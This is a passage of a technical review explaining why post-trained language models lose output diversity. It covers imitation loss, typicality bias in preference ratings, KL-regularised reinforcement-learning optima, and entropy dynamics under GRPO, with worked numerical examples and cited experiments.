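Think models normally write out their reasoning before they answer. To test whether this makes their answers less diverse, Karouzos and colleagues made the models answer directly, and concluded that this restored no diversity. Their figures support this for most tasks but not for summarisation, where embedding distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323 on Reddit posts and also rose sharply on two sets of news articles. But the summaries became much worse, so much of the extra variety may come from bad summaries.

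### Errors removed or alternatives lost?

For six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues repeated the embedding measurement on correct responses alone. If all of a model's lost variety had been errors, its correct responses would be as varied as the pretrained model's. The share of the loss that remained among correct responses was:

| Task | Share of the loss that was real narrowing |
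|---|---|
| Following checkable instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three sets) | 57–64% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | under 10% |

So the claim that post-training merely removes mistakes is roughly right for HumanEval and mostly wrong for IFEval. Even the HumanEval figure may be too low, because general-purpose text embeddings are a crude way to compare programs. When Karouzos and colleagues compared code structure, they found that Think's correct programs were fairly similar. The split is also one level coarser than the one Yu and colleagues propose, since it doesn't separate lost strategies from lost wording.

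The narrowing reduces the benefit of majority voting, in which people sample several answers and take the most common one. Voting raised Think's accuracy on GSM8K by only 0.4 percentage points, but Think was already 93% accurate, so it had little room to improve. A fairer test compares an RL-Zero model with Think without its reasoning, since both were about 49% accurate on algebra problems. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think without its reasoning.

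### Why imitation narrows a model

Supervised fine-tuning minimises cross-entropy, which at each position is minus the log-probability of the token in the example. A gradient step on the logits raises that token's logit in proportion to one minus its probability, and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that other token's probability. Suppose a story could continue equally well with "river" or "road", the model gives each a probability of 0.45, and the example has "river". The step raises the logit of "river" by 0.55 units and lowers that of "road" by 0.45, because the loss includes no information about "road" being an equally good continuation.

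If the data contained different continuations of the same text, the model would learn to give each a probability matching its share of the data. But long passages almost never recur, so the model usually sees only one continuation of each, and repeated passes over a small dataset make it increasingly certain of that one. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) attributes the loss of variety to the model neglecting patterns that are rare in the fine-tuning data and forgetting alternatives it learned in pretraining.

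The loss of variety depends heavily on the amount of training. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compared three checkpoints on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Between the first and the second, pass@1 rose from 9.7% to 15.2% and pass@k from 23.4% to 30.5%. Further training, until the loss was almost zero, raised pass@1 only to 15.8% and cut pass@k to 27.0%, while token entropy fell from 0.184 to 0.024. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) found a similar fall in pass@k with Gemma-2-2B. As imitation continued, success rates varied more between problems, and extra attempts help little on a problem that the model almost never solves.

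Fine-tuning on more varied examples helps, which supports the explanation that Karouzos and colleagues give for Olmo 3. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen3 model on twelve solutions to each problem, written either by twelve teachers or by one. After the same reinforcement learning, the model trained on solutions from twelve teachers solved more problems within 64 attempts. Choosing solutions that used different approaches helped even when they all came from one teacher.

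Another option is to change the loss. Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that the existing loss GEM has the same gradient as cross-entropy computed on a sharpened copy of the model's distribution. If the example's token has probability 0.9 and a single alternative has 0.1, cross-entropy still pushes toward the example's token with a strength of 0.1. At temperature 0.5, the sharpened probabilities are 0.988 and 0.012, so the push is only 0.012 and the alternative keeps its probability for longer. Their own loss, TOFU, also gives more weight to tokens that the model predicts poorly, and it increased diversity while keeping quality competitive. *SED-SFT* (Chen, Liu and Meng, 2026) instead encourages entropy only at selected tokens, because variety would introduce mistakes at many positions. Average scores after later reinforcement learning rose by 2.06 points for one model and 1.20 for another.

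### A preference for familiar text

The preference stage can narrow outputs for a different reason, which lies in the judgments themselves. Psychologists have long found that people like things that are familiar and easy to process. Zhang and colleagues argue that annotators therefore favour conventional responses, and they call this *typicality bias*. They model the reward as

$$r = q + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$$

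plus noise, where $q$ is how good the response really is and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the pretrained model's probability for it, stands in for how typical it is. A positive $\alpha$ means that typical text gets extra credit.

To estimate $\alpha$, they took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. Both responses in a pair had the same correctness score, so differences in that score could not explain any link between typicality and the overall helpfulness rating. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 using one pretrained model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another, both clearly above zero. Typical text may also be clearer or better organised, though, so a positive $\alpha$ doesn't by itself show that raters are biased.

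The extra term sharpens the distribution, whatever its source. Under the KL-penalised objective, the optimal policy gives responses of equal true quality probabilities proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\gamma}$, where $\gamma = 1 + \alpha/\beta$ and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the pretrained model gives three equally good jokes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, then $\gamma$ is 3 and the probabilities become 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The effective number of jokes falls from 2.8 to 1.9, with no gain in quality. The HelpSteer estimates are evidence for the direction of this effect but not its size, because Zhang and colleagues fitted them to log-likelihood per token, whereas the formula uses the log-likelihood of the whole response.

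Replacing human annotators with models may not remove the bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites work by Wataoka and colleagues showing that model judges prefer text they can easily predict. More reassuringly, the paper itself finds that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes which text it prefers as a judge.

Typicality bias can't be the whole explanation, since more than two-thirds of the diversity loss in the Tulu poems came during imitation, before any training on preference data. The Tulu models could still produce much of the missing variety, but the ordinary prompt no longer elicited it. When Zhang and colleagues asked the DPO-trained model for several poems at once, each with a probability, diversity returned to about two-thirds of the pretrained level. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at inference time cannot fix the collapse on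 their own, but the only such change they tested was removing the written reasoning.

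## Why does maximising reward concentrate outputs on a few answers?

Narrow training data partly explains the concentration, but reinforcement learning could concentrate a model's outputs even with perfect data and unlimited computing power, because the policy that earns the highest score may itself be narrow. When many policies tie for the highest score, the learning process tends to produce one that favours answers that are already common.

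### The best policy under a KL penalty

The exact solution that DPO relies on also determines how varied the best policy can be. To derive it, write the expected reward and the KL penalty for a single prompt as one sum:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R(y)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominators don't add up to 1 across responses. Call their total $Z$ and divide each of them by it, which gives the solution as a proper distribution:

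$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

The objective then equals $-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta\log Z$. The second term is the same for every policy, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this argument.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, study the shape of this optimum by comparing two responses. $Z$ cancels, which leaves

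$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{R(y_1)-R(y_2)}{\beta}$$

### When correct answers earn equal rewards

Suppose a prompt asks for a number whose square is 9. The reference model answers 3 with probability 0.60, −3 with probability 0.06, and incorrectly with probability 0.34. A verifier gives both correct answers a reward of 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula multiplies the weight of each correct answer by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. After rescaling, 3 has a probability of 0.909, −3 has 0.091, and all wrong answers together have 0.00002.

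The optimal policy still gives 3 ten times the probability of −3. Changing $\beta$ would change how many errors remain but not this ratio, because the two answers' equal rewards cancel. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as collapse by design, since the optimal policy almost always gives the same answer. But the 10 to 1 ratio came from the reference model, and optimisation removed only errors. If the reference model had given 3 and −3 equal probabilities, the optimal policy would have too. With equal rewards, then, the objective explains why reinforcement learning fails to broaden a narrow starting distribution, but not why correct answers become less varied than they were at the start.

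Adding $\beta\log 10$, or 0.23, to the reward for −3 would make the two answers equally likely. GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), adds bonuses of this kind.

### When one answer scores slightly higher

Reward models rarely give two responses exactly the same score. If the reference model finds two poems equally likely and one scores 0.05 higher, then at $\beta = 0.01$ the optimal policy is $e^5$, or about 148, times likelier to produce the higher-scoring poem. A gap that small could easily be noise in the reward model. GX-Chen and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a gap of 0.1 at $\beta = 0.001$ makes one response more than $10^{43}$ times likelier than the other.

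GRPO can make small gaps matter even more, because it divides rewards by the group's standard deviation. If half of a group scores 0.90 and the other half 0.95, the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as for scores of 0 and 1.

The reference model can outweigh a reward gap if $\beta$ is large enough. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, two responses had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, but the lower-reward response was 6.7 times as likely under the reference model. The formula predicts equal probabilities at $\beta = 0.132$. The lower-reward response was indeed more likely under the trained policy at $\beta = 0.15$, and the higher-reward response was more likely at $\beta = 0.10$.

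Huang, Xu and Li (2026) apply similar reasoning to whole strategies in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*. They prove that once the gap between the best and second-best strategies is large enough relative to $\beta$, the optimum puts nearly all its probability on the best one. This holds for both the KL penalty and the related Jensen–Shannon penalty.

How strongly this applies to a verifier's rewards depends on what the policy can change. Suppose a student model solves geometry problems by algebra with 95% success and by diagrams with 90%, and the reference model uses both methods equally often. If training can change only the choice of method, the expected rewards differ by 0.05, and the optimum at $\beta = 0.01$ uses algebra 148 times as often as diagrams. If training can also remove the failed attempts within each method, the response-level formula applies, and the optimum uses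 algebra only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, times as often. A real model probably falls between these extremes, since some errors are hard to separate from the method that produces them.

### Would a different penalty help?

The KL divergence isn't symmetric. The usual penalty, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, is called the reverse KL, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ is the forward KL. Textbooks describe the reverse KL as "mode seeking" and the forward KL as "mass covering". Fitting a single bell curve to a target with two peaks by minimising the reverse KL tends to place the curve on one peak, while minimising the forward KL spreads it over both. This seems to imply that a forward KL penalty would keep a language model's outputs varied.

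GX-Chen and colleagues explain why this doesn't follow. The bell curve has to choose because it can't have two peaks, but a flexible model can match a two-peaked target under either divergence. The penalty also compares the policy with the reference model, not with an ideal distribution over good answers, so the forward KL covers whatever the reference model covers, in similar proportions. Its optimum is

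$$\pi^*_{\mathrm{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - R(y)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two responses with equal rewards have the same denominator, so they again keep their reference ratio. In the example with 3 and −3, the forward KL optimum at $\beta = 0.1$ gives them probabilities of 0.880 and 0.088 and leaves 0.032 for errors. That is still 10 to 1, with many more mistakes than under the reverse KL.

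The forward KL does make a difference when rewards are unequal, as the two formulas show for a pair of responses that the reference model gives a probability of one half each and whose rewards differ by 0.05:

| Penalty weight | Ratio under reverse KL | Ratio under forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.04 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| 0.01 | 148 | 10 |
| 0.001 | about $5\times10^{21}$ | 100 |

As the penalty weakens, the ratio grows roughly in proportion to $1/\beta$ under forward KL, but exponentially in $1/\beta$ under reverse KL. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposing view that researchers have overlooked other divergences as a remedy for lost variety, and it may therefore be partly right. A forward KL penalty could help preserve answers with slightly lower scores, but at its optimum it can't make a rare correct answer more common relative to an equally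 rewarded one.

An entropy bonus has a different weakness. If the objective adds $\eta$ times the entropy of whole responses to the KL-penalised reward, the optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(\beta+\eta)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta+\eta}\right)$$

The entropy bonus flattens the reference model's preferences. With $\eta = \beta$, two equally rewarded responses with a probability ratio of 10 to 1 under the reference model end at 3.2 to 1. With no KL penalty, all responses with the same reward become equally likely, including all the wrong ones. But probability still depends exponentially on reward, so with an entropy bonus of 0.01 and no KL penalty, a reward gap of 0.05 again gives a ratio of 148 to 1.

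### Learning without a penalty

Without a KL penalty, as in DAPO, the best policy gives all the probability to the response with the highest reward. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) point out in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that if several responses tie, any split of the probability among them is optimal. If 3 and −3 are both correct, a policy that always answers 3 scores the same as one that alternates between them, so which policy training produces depends on how the policy learns.

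Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the simplest version of this process. Each outcome $i$ has its own logit $z_i$ and softmax probability $p_i$, and training follows the exact gradient of expected reward in infinitely small steps. The advantage $a_i$ is the outcome's reward minus the policy's current average reward. Differentiating the softmax gives

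$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = p_i a_i, \qquad \frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

The factor $p_i$ appears because outcomes that the policy samples more often contribute more to the gradient. At the start of the example, the average reward is 0.66, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.34. The logit of 3 rises at a rate of 0.60 × 0.34 = 0.204, while the logit of −3 rises at only 0.06 × 0.34 = 0.0204. Training therefore widens the gap between two equally good answers, even with perfect exploration and no sampling noise.

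### Is collapse inevitable, and is it exponential?

With equal rewards, the equation from Sinha and colleagues gives a correct answer an advantage equal to the share of answers that still fail, $F$. The log-ratio between outcomes therefore grows at a rate of $(p_1 - p_2)F$, and this growth slows as the policy makes fewer mistakes. This supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that the ratio grows exponentially and that collapse is inevitable even with equal rewards.

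Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, study the same dynamics and make it possible to follow the whole path. They define $v_i = e^{-z_i}$ and prove that the difference between the $v$ values of two equally rewarded options never changes. The ratio of the commoner option to the rarer one is then $1 + c/v_1$, where $c$ is that constant difference. It always rises, because $v_1$ falls as the commoner option's logit grows. The logits' changes also sum to zero, which is enough to calculate the path for the example, treating all errors as one outcome:

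| Share of errors | Training time (arbitrary units) | Probability of −3 | Ratio of 3 to −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 0 | 0.060 | 10 |
| 10% | 6 | 0.042 | 20 |
| 1% | 54 | 0.015 | 65 |
| 0.1% | about 510 | 0.005 | 204 |

If the log-ratio had kept growing at its initial rate, the ratio at time 54 would have been about 200,000 instead of 65. Late in training, when nearly every answer is 3, the share of errors $F$ shrinks at a rate of about $2F^2$, so $F$ is about $1/(2t)$. The log-ratio then also grows at a rate of about $1/(2t)$, so the ratio grows as the square root of time. With many different wrong answers instead of one, the exponent rises from 1/2 towards 1. The rarer answer does disappear in the limit, so Sinha and colleagues are right about the direction, but the ratio grows as a power of time rather than exponentially.

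GRPO's standardised advantages speed this up. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives how quickly the share of bad responses falls under group normalisation. Under its formula, $F$ shrinks roughly as $1/t^2$ when the verifier is perfect, so the ratio grows as a higher power of $t$, but still not exponentially. Updates also become rare, because all-correct groups have zero advantages. At a 1% error rate, 85% of groups of 16 rollouts are all correct.

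Exponential growth does occur under natural gradient ascent, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the distribution rather than the logits. This cancels the factor $p_i$, so the log-ratio changes at a rate of $r_i - r_j$. Unequal rewards therefore make the ratio grow exponentially, but equal rewards leave it unchanged. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, use dynamics of this type and find that GRPO preserves the proportions of correct responses, apart from random drift caused by small batches. Of the two models of learning, only the one that measures steps in the logits makes equally rewarded answers collapse, and that collapse is not exponential.

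A KL penalty also changes the conclusion. Sinha and colleagues write that their equation holds with KL regularisation as long as the objective remains expected return, but adding the penalty changes the objective. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) notes that if the reference model gives every answer some probability, so does the unique optimum. In the example, the optimum gives the two answers probabilities of 0.909 and 0.091, and a policy that reaches it stops changing. A real run may not reach it, because the penalty's gradient on an answer's logit is also multiplied by the answer's probability, so an answer that has become rare recovers slowly.

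### What happens in practice

Sampling makes the process less predictable. An answer with a 6% probability appears in 63% of groups of 16 rollouts, but one with a 1.5% probability appears in only 21%. A correct answer that never appears can't be reinforced. Lochab and colleagues trained a small softmax policy with three correct outputs that started out equally likely. GRPO amplified whichever output happened to be sampled more often, until the policy collapsed onto an arbitrary one of the three.

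The formula for the optimum describes the policy that training would reach if it ran perfectly. The learning dynamics describe how the policy changes during training and which of several equally good policies it approaches.

| | Equal rewards | Unequal rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Optimum with a KL penalty | Reference ratio stays the same | Ratio grows exponentially with the gap divided by $\beta$ |
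| Optimum without a penalty | Any division is equally good | The best answer has all the probability |
| Ordinary gradient, no penalty | The commoner answer gains, ever more slowly | The best answer wins eventually |
| Natural gradient, no penalty | Ratio stays the same, apart from noise | Ratio grows exponentially with time |

An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues shows why both accounts are needed. They asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both answers equally, with a KL penalty. Across several penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one answer. In most, it was 1, which the original model gave more often. Amplification combined with sampling noise can explain why some runs ended up giving the less likely answer, but the optimum can't, because it would have kept the original ratio in every run.

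Sinha and colleagues found something similar in a grid world where 35 paths led to one goal and 7 to another, with equal rewards. GRPO with an entropy bonus produced a policy that almost always went to the first goal. If the bonus applied to whole paths, the optimal policy would use all 42 equally and reach the first goal only five times as often as the second, so the trained policy was more concentrated than the optimum for its own objective.

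When rewards are unequal, the behaviour that earns less can disappear even if it would be useful elsewhere. Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B to answer as one of two characters, each about half the time. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the opposite. The underlying questions were the same under both labels. After reinforcement learning on the A questions alone, the model almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on the A questions and fell from 40% to zero on the B questions.

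These are small, artificial tasks, and a language model doesn't have a separate logit for every answer. Its responses share parameters, so reinforcing one also changes the probability of others. Huang and colleagues measured this effect on mathematics problems with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Reinforcing a solution tended to raise the probability of others that used the same method, but had a weak or negative effect on those that used different methods, so it is reasonable to treat methods as competitors, at least roughly.

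Evidence from larger models suggests that maximising reward does concentrate outputs on fewer correct answers, but often only modestly. Yu and colleagues' Qwen2.5 models lost only some of their correct strategies, whereas a KL-regularised optimum with equal rewards would have kept all of them. Kirk and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty made summaries less varied. The optimum does not predict this either, which suggests that their runs had not reached it.

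The likely cause of lost variety therefore depends on the kind of reward. A reward model almost always gives different answers different scores, so with a weak KL penalty the optimal policy can be extremely narrow, and better optimisation would reduce variety further. A verifier gives all correct answers the same score, so most of the additional narrowing among them should come from the learning process. In that case, different random seeds should sometimes favour different correct answers, and the ratio between those answers' probabilities should change most while the model is still making mistakes.

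## How does entropy fall during GRPO training?

Token entropy usually falls fastest at the start of GRPO training, while accuracy is still rising quickly. Whether a single update lowers or raises entropy depends mostly on how probable the rewarded tokens already were.

### The typical curve

Hatamizadeh, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2026), in *iGRPO*, recorded average token entropy while training the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 7,500 competition problems. Under their baseline, plain GRPO with no KL penalty or entropy bonus, entropy fell from 2.45 nats to 0.60 in the first tenth of training and to 0.42 by 30%, then stayed there. These values are equivalent to choosing among about 11.6, 1.8 and 1.5 equally likely tokens at each step ($e$ raised to the entropy).

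That starting level is unusually high. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured 0.37 nats for Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training, less than the DeepSeek model had at the end. Entropy levels are therefore hard to compare between models, but the curve has a similar shape across them. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, for 2,400 gradient steps. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 steps. By step 800, a third of the way through training, both figures were above 90%.

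Wording becomes less varied as token entropy falls. Jin and colleagues counted distinct n-grams in the responses during four training runs, and the counts had an average rank correlation of 0.88 with token entropy.

### Does a model pay for accuracy with entropy?

Cui and colleagues found that a simple formula fits the relationship between entropy and accuracy in runs that do nothing to preserve entropy:

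$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

Here $R$ is accuracy on validation problems, $H$ is average token entropy, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted for each model and dataset. Accuracy reaches its ceiling of $b - a$ when entropy reaches zero. For example, if $a$ is 0.15 and $b$ is 0.60, accuracy is 35% at 0.5 nats, 43% at 0.1 nats and 45% at zero, so reducing entropy from 0.1 nats to zero raises accuracy by less than two percentage points.

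Cui and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 36 training steps of Qwen2.5 models and used it to predict accuracy over the next 200, with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in code. Changing the reinforcement-learning algorithm barely affected the formula's constants. They concluded that the policy gains reward by losing entropy, that the model and data determine the maximum reward in advance, and that extra computing power will bring little benefit unless entropy is kept from running out.

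But a good fit doesn't show that accuracy can rise only if entropy falls. Both quantities change quickly at first and then level off, so a smooth formula could link them even if neither caused the other. A better test is to keep entropy high and see whether accuracy suffers, as Jin and colleagues did with an entropy bonus that applies only when entropy is below a target. Their model finished with 0.31 nats of entropy, against 0.018 without the bonus, and averaged 45.4% on five mathematics benchmarks, against 45.0%. The difference in accuracy is too small to count as a gain, but the model kept 17 times as much entropy with no apparent loss of accuracy. This result doesn't contradict the fit, which covers only runs without such a bonus and which Cui and colleagues say may not be universal.

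Across runs, however, higher entropy can accompany better performance. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks completed by operating simulated apps. Runs with more entropy over the whole course of training reached higher test accuracy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that in mathematics, higher entropy went with higher pass@32 but had no clear relationship with average accuracy over 32 samples. Accuracy can thus rise as entropy falls within one run, even while runs that lose entropy more slowly do better overall. The ceiling is therefore best understood as a prediction for one training recipe rather than a limit on what the model can learn.

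### How one update changes entropy

Suppose an update changes the logit of each token $v$ by a small amount $\Delta z_v$. The softmax then changes the token's probability by $\pi(v)(\Delta z_v - \overline{\Delta z})$, where $\overline{\Delta z}$ is the average logit change under the policy. Putting this into the entropy formula gives

$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_v \pi(v)\,(\Delta z_v - \overline{\Delta z})\,\log\pi(v) = -\,\mathrm{Cov}_{v\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(v),\,\Delta z_v\big)$$

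The covariance is positive when the logits of likely tokens rise relative to those of unlikely ones, and entropy then falls. Cui and colleagues, who build on a derivation by Liu, combine this with the two learning rules from the previous section. Under natural gradient ascent, a token's logit changes by $\eta A(v)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $A(v)$ the token's advantage, so

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{v\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(v),\,A(v)\big)$$

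Under the ordinary gradient, the logit changes by $\eta\,\pi(v)A(v)$, and $\pi(v)A(v)$ replaces $A(v)$ in the covariance.

For example, a policy that assigns probabilities of 0.7 to "so", 0.2 to "then" and 0.1 to "but" as the next word has an entropy of 0.802 nats. If only "so" earns a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.7 and the advantages are 0.3, −0.7 and −0.7. The table shows what happens when each word in turn is the only one rewarded.

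| Rewarded word | Covariance, natural gradient | Covariance, ordinary gradient | Entropy after a natural-gradient step with $\eta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "so" (0.7) | +0.31 | +0.10 | 0.770 |
| "then" (0.2) | −0.16 | −0.07 | 0.818 |
| "but" (0.1) | −0.15 | −0.03 | 0.817 |

Rewarding the likely word lowers entropy, and rewarding either of the others raises it. Under the natural gradient, the threshold between the two effects is a probability of $e^{-H}$, which is 0.45 here. Under the ordinary gradient, entropy recovers especially slowly when rare words are rewarded, because a reward for "but" raises entropy only a third as much as a reward for "so" lowers it.

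The three covariances in each column add up to zero, so their effects would cancel out on average if each word were equally likely to be right. Entropy tends to fall because the tokens to which a pretrained model gives high probability are already more likely to earn a reward. For example, if "so" is right 70% of the time, "then" 20% and "but" 10%, matching the policy's probabilities, the average covariance under the natural gradient is +0.17 and entropy falls. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed positive throughout training and was larger on easier prompts, as expected from this explanation.

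### What the simple rule leaves out

The derivation treats every token's logit as independent of the others, although all of them depend on the same parameters. Petrenko and colleagues prove a more general result for an update computed from a single context:

$$\Delta H \approx -\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{a,a'\sim\pi}\big[A(a)\,L(a')\;u(a)^{\top}u(a')\big]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $L(a')$ is the log-probability of token $a'$ minus the average log-probability. The vector $u(a)$ is the gradient of $\log\pi(a)$ with respect to all the network's parameters. The product $u(a)^{\top}u(a')$ measures how much a step that makes $a$ more likely also makes $a'$ more likely.

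Petrenko and colleagues recover the simple rule for the ordinary gradient by assuming that this product is zero for any two different tokens and that all the gradients have the same length. The first assumption leaves out the effect of one token's update on another. For instance, rewarding "so" might also raise the probability of a rare synonym such as "hence". If that effect were strong enough, entropy could rise where the simple rule predicts a fall.

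Even the general theorem leaves out the effect of updates in other contexts, and this effect can be considerable. Jin and colleagues measured the model's entropy as it predicted the text of the prompts, a task GRPO never rewards. That entropy also fell during training, and it fell more on competition problems than on unrelated instruction-following prompts.

### Does the rule hold in real runs?

Cui and colleagues tested the rule by training Qwen2.5-7B with one update per batch. They treated each whole response as a single action and computed the covariance within each group of rollouts. Both the covariance and the rate at which entropy fell were high at first and lower later. This supports the rule only weakly, because many quantities start high and decline during training.

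Jin and colleagues measured the covariance between log-probabilities and advantages at individual steps of five training runs of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in both its ordinary and natural-gradient forms. The rank correlations between these covariances and the actual changes in entropy were generally small.

Yu and colleagues found almost the opposite. They predicted whether entropy would rise or fall between successive checkpoints in 11 training runs, and were right in 42 of 44 cases. The median error in the predicted size of the change was 12.7%. They left out a twelfth run, in which training had failed.

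These results are compatible because the two groups tested different parts of the argument. Yu and colleagues put the actual logit changes into the covariance formula, so they tested only the step from logits to entropy, a mathematical approximation that should hold whenever the changes are small. Jin and colleagues started from the advantages, so their test also depended on whether logits change in proportion to advantages.

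That proportionality holds for the simplest form of gradient ascent, but most developers use AdamW, an optimiser that scales each parameter's step according to the size of that parameter's recent gradients and keeps some of the direction of earlier steps. Jin and colleagues hypothesise that this explains their weak correlations. The time scale probably matters too, because entropy fluctuates from step to step and much of that noise should average out between Yu and colleagues' widely spaced checkpoints.

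The rule is therefore useful for explaining a change in entropy once the logit changes are known, but unreliable for predicting the next step from the advantages. It can also help identify the tokens responsible. In Yu and colleagues' GRPO models, the top 1% of tokens accounted for about 10% of the positive covariance in correct responses, but 83% to 92% in wrong ones. Methods such as Clip-Cov and KL-Cov restrict updates on high-covariance tokens for this reason.

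### What makes entropy fall faster?

Jin and colleagues varied the number of updates per batch. Every update after the first is off-policy. Accuracy and pass@64 in the table are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Updates per batch | Final entropy | Accuracy | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1 | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| | 2 | 0.023 | 44.8% | 73.2% |
| | 4 | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
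| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1 | 0.136 | 26.0% | 53.7% |
| | 2 | 0.050 | 22.3% | 57.4% |
| | 4 | 0.038 | 21.4% | 57.4% |

Entropy fell further with more updates in both models. The extra updates slightly improved Qwen's accuracy but reduced its pass@64, while they reduced Llama's accuracy and raised its pass@64. However, when Jin and colleagues raised the upper clipping bound enough for entropy to increase during training, more updates made it increase faster.

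These runs can't separate the effect of outdated rollouts from that of taking more steps. The same problem affects a comparison by Petrenko and colleagues between GRPO and RLOO, a method that compares each rollout's reward with the average of the others in its group. Their RLOO runs made one update per batch, while their GRPO runs went through each batch twice in smaller parts. GRPO lost nearly 90% of its entropy, and RLOO lost considerably less. GRPO also divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, but that is unlikely to be the main cause of the difference, because a third method, LOOP, skips the division but reuses its rollouts as GRPO does, and its entropy behaved very much like GRPO's.

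Jin and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B ended training with lower entropy when they used fewer problems. Final entropy was 0.118 with the full set of about 17,000 problems, 0.029 with 616 problems chosen at random, and 0.024 with 616 taken from the largest clusters of similar problems. The clustered subset gave slightly higher accuracy than the full set (45.1% against 44.1%) but lower pass@64 (69.6% against 74.4%).

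Most of this effect seems to come from the number of problems rather than their similarity. At each of the five subset sizes, the clustered and random sets ended with fairly similar entropies, and at one size the clustered set kept more entropy. A small set can lower entropy because the policy trains on the same problems repeatedly and assigns higher probability to its solutions.

**Learning from successes.** When Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on tokens with positive or zero advantages, its final entropy was 0.015. When they used only tokens with negative or zero advantages, it was 0.884, more than twice the level before training. Llama showed the same pattern, with final entropies of 0.028 and 2.18 respectively.

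They explain this by sampling frequency: the policy samples likely tokens more often, so positive advantages reinforce them more often and negative advantages suppress them more often. But this can't be the full explanation. If every sampled word in the earlier example received an advantage of +1, the logit of "so" would rise by 0.3 in the 70% of cases where the policy sampled it and fall by 0.7 in the other 30%, for an average change of zero.

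The same cancellation applies to whole responses. The gradients of their log-probabilities average to zero over all of a policy's possible rollouts, so pushing towards the correct ones has the same expected direction as pushing away from the wrong ones. The contrast Jin and colleagues found must therefore come from something this calculation leaves out. Clipping is one candidate, because it treats positive and negative advantages differently and could have taken effect in all of these runs, which made four updates per batch.

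Too much supervised fine-tuning can remove most of a policy's entropy before reinforcement learning begins, as it did in the experiment from *When RL Fails after SFT*. The policy's rollouts then differ very little, so GRPO has little to compare.

### When every rollout gets the same reward

GRPO learns from differences between rewards in a group. If a policy solves a problem with probability $p$, the expected variance of the rewards among $g$ independent rollouts is

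$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}] = p(1-p)\,\frac{g-1}{g}$$
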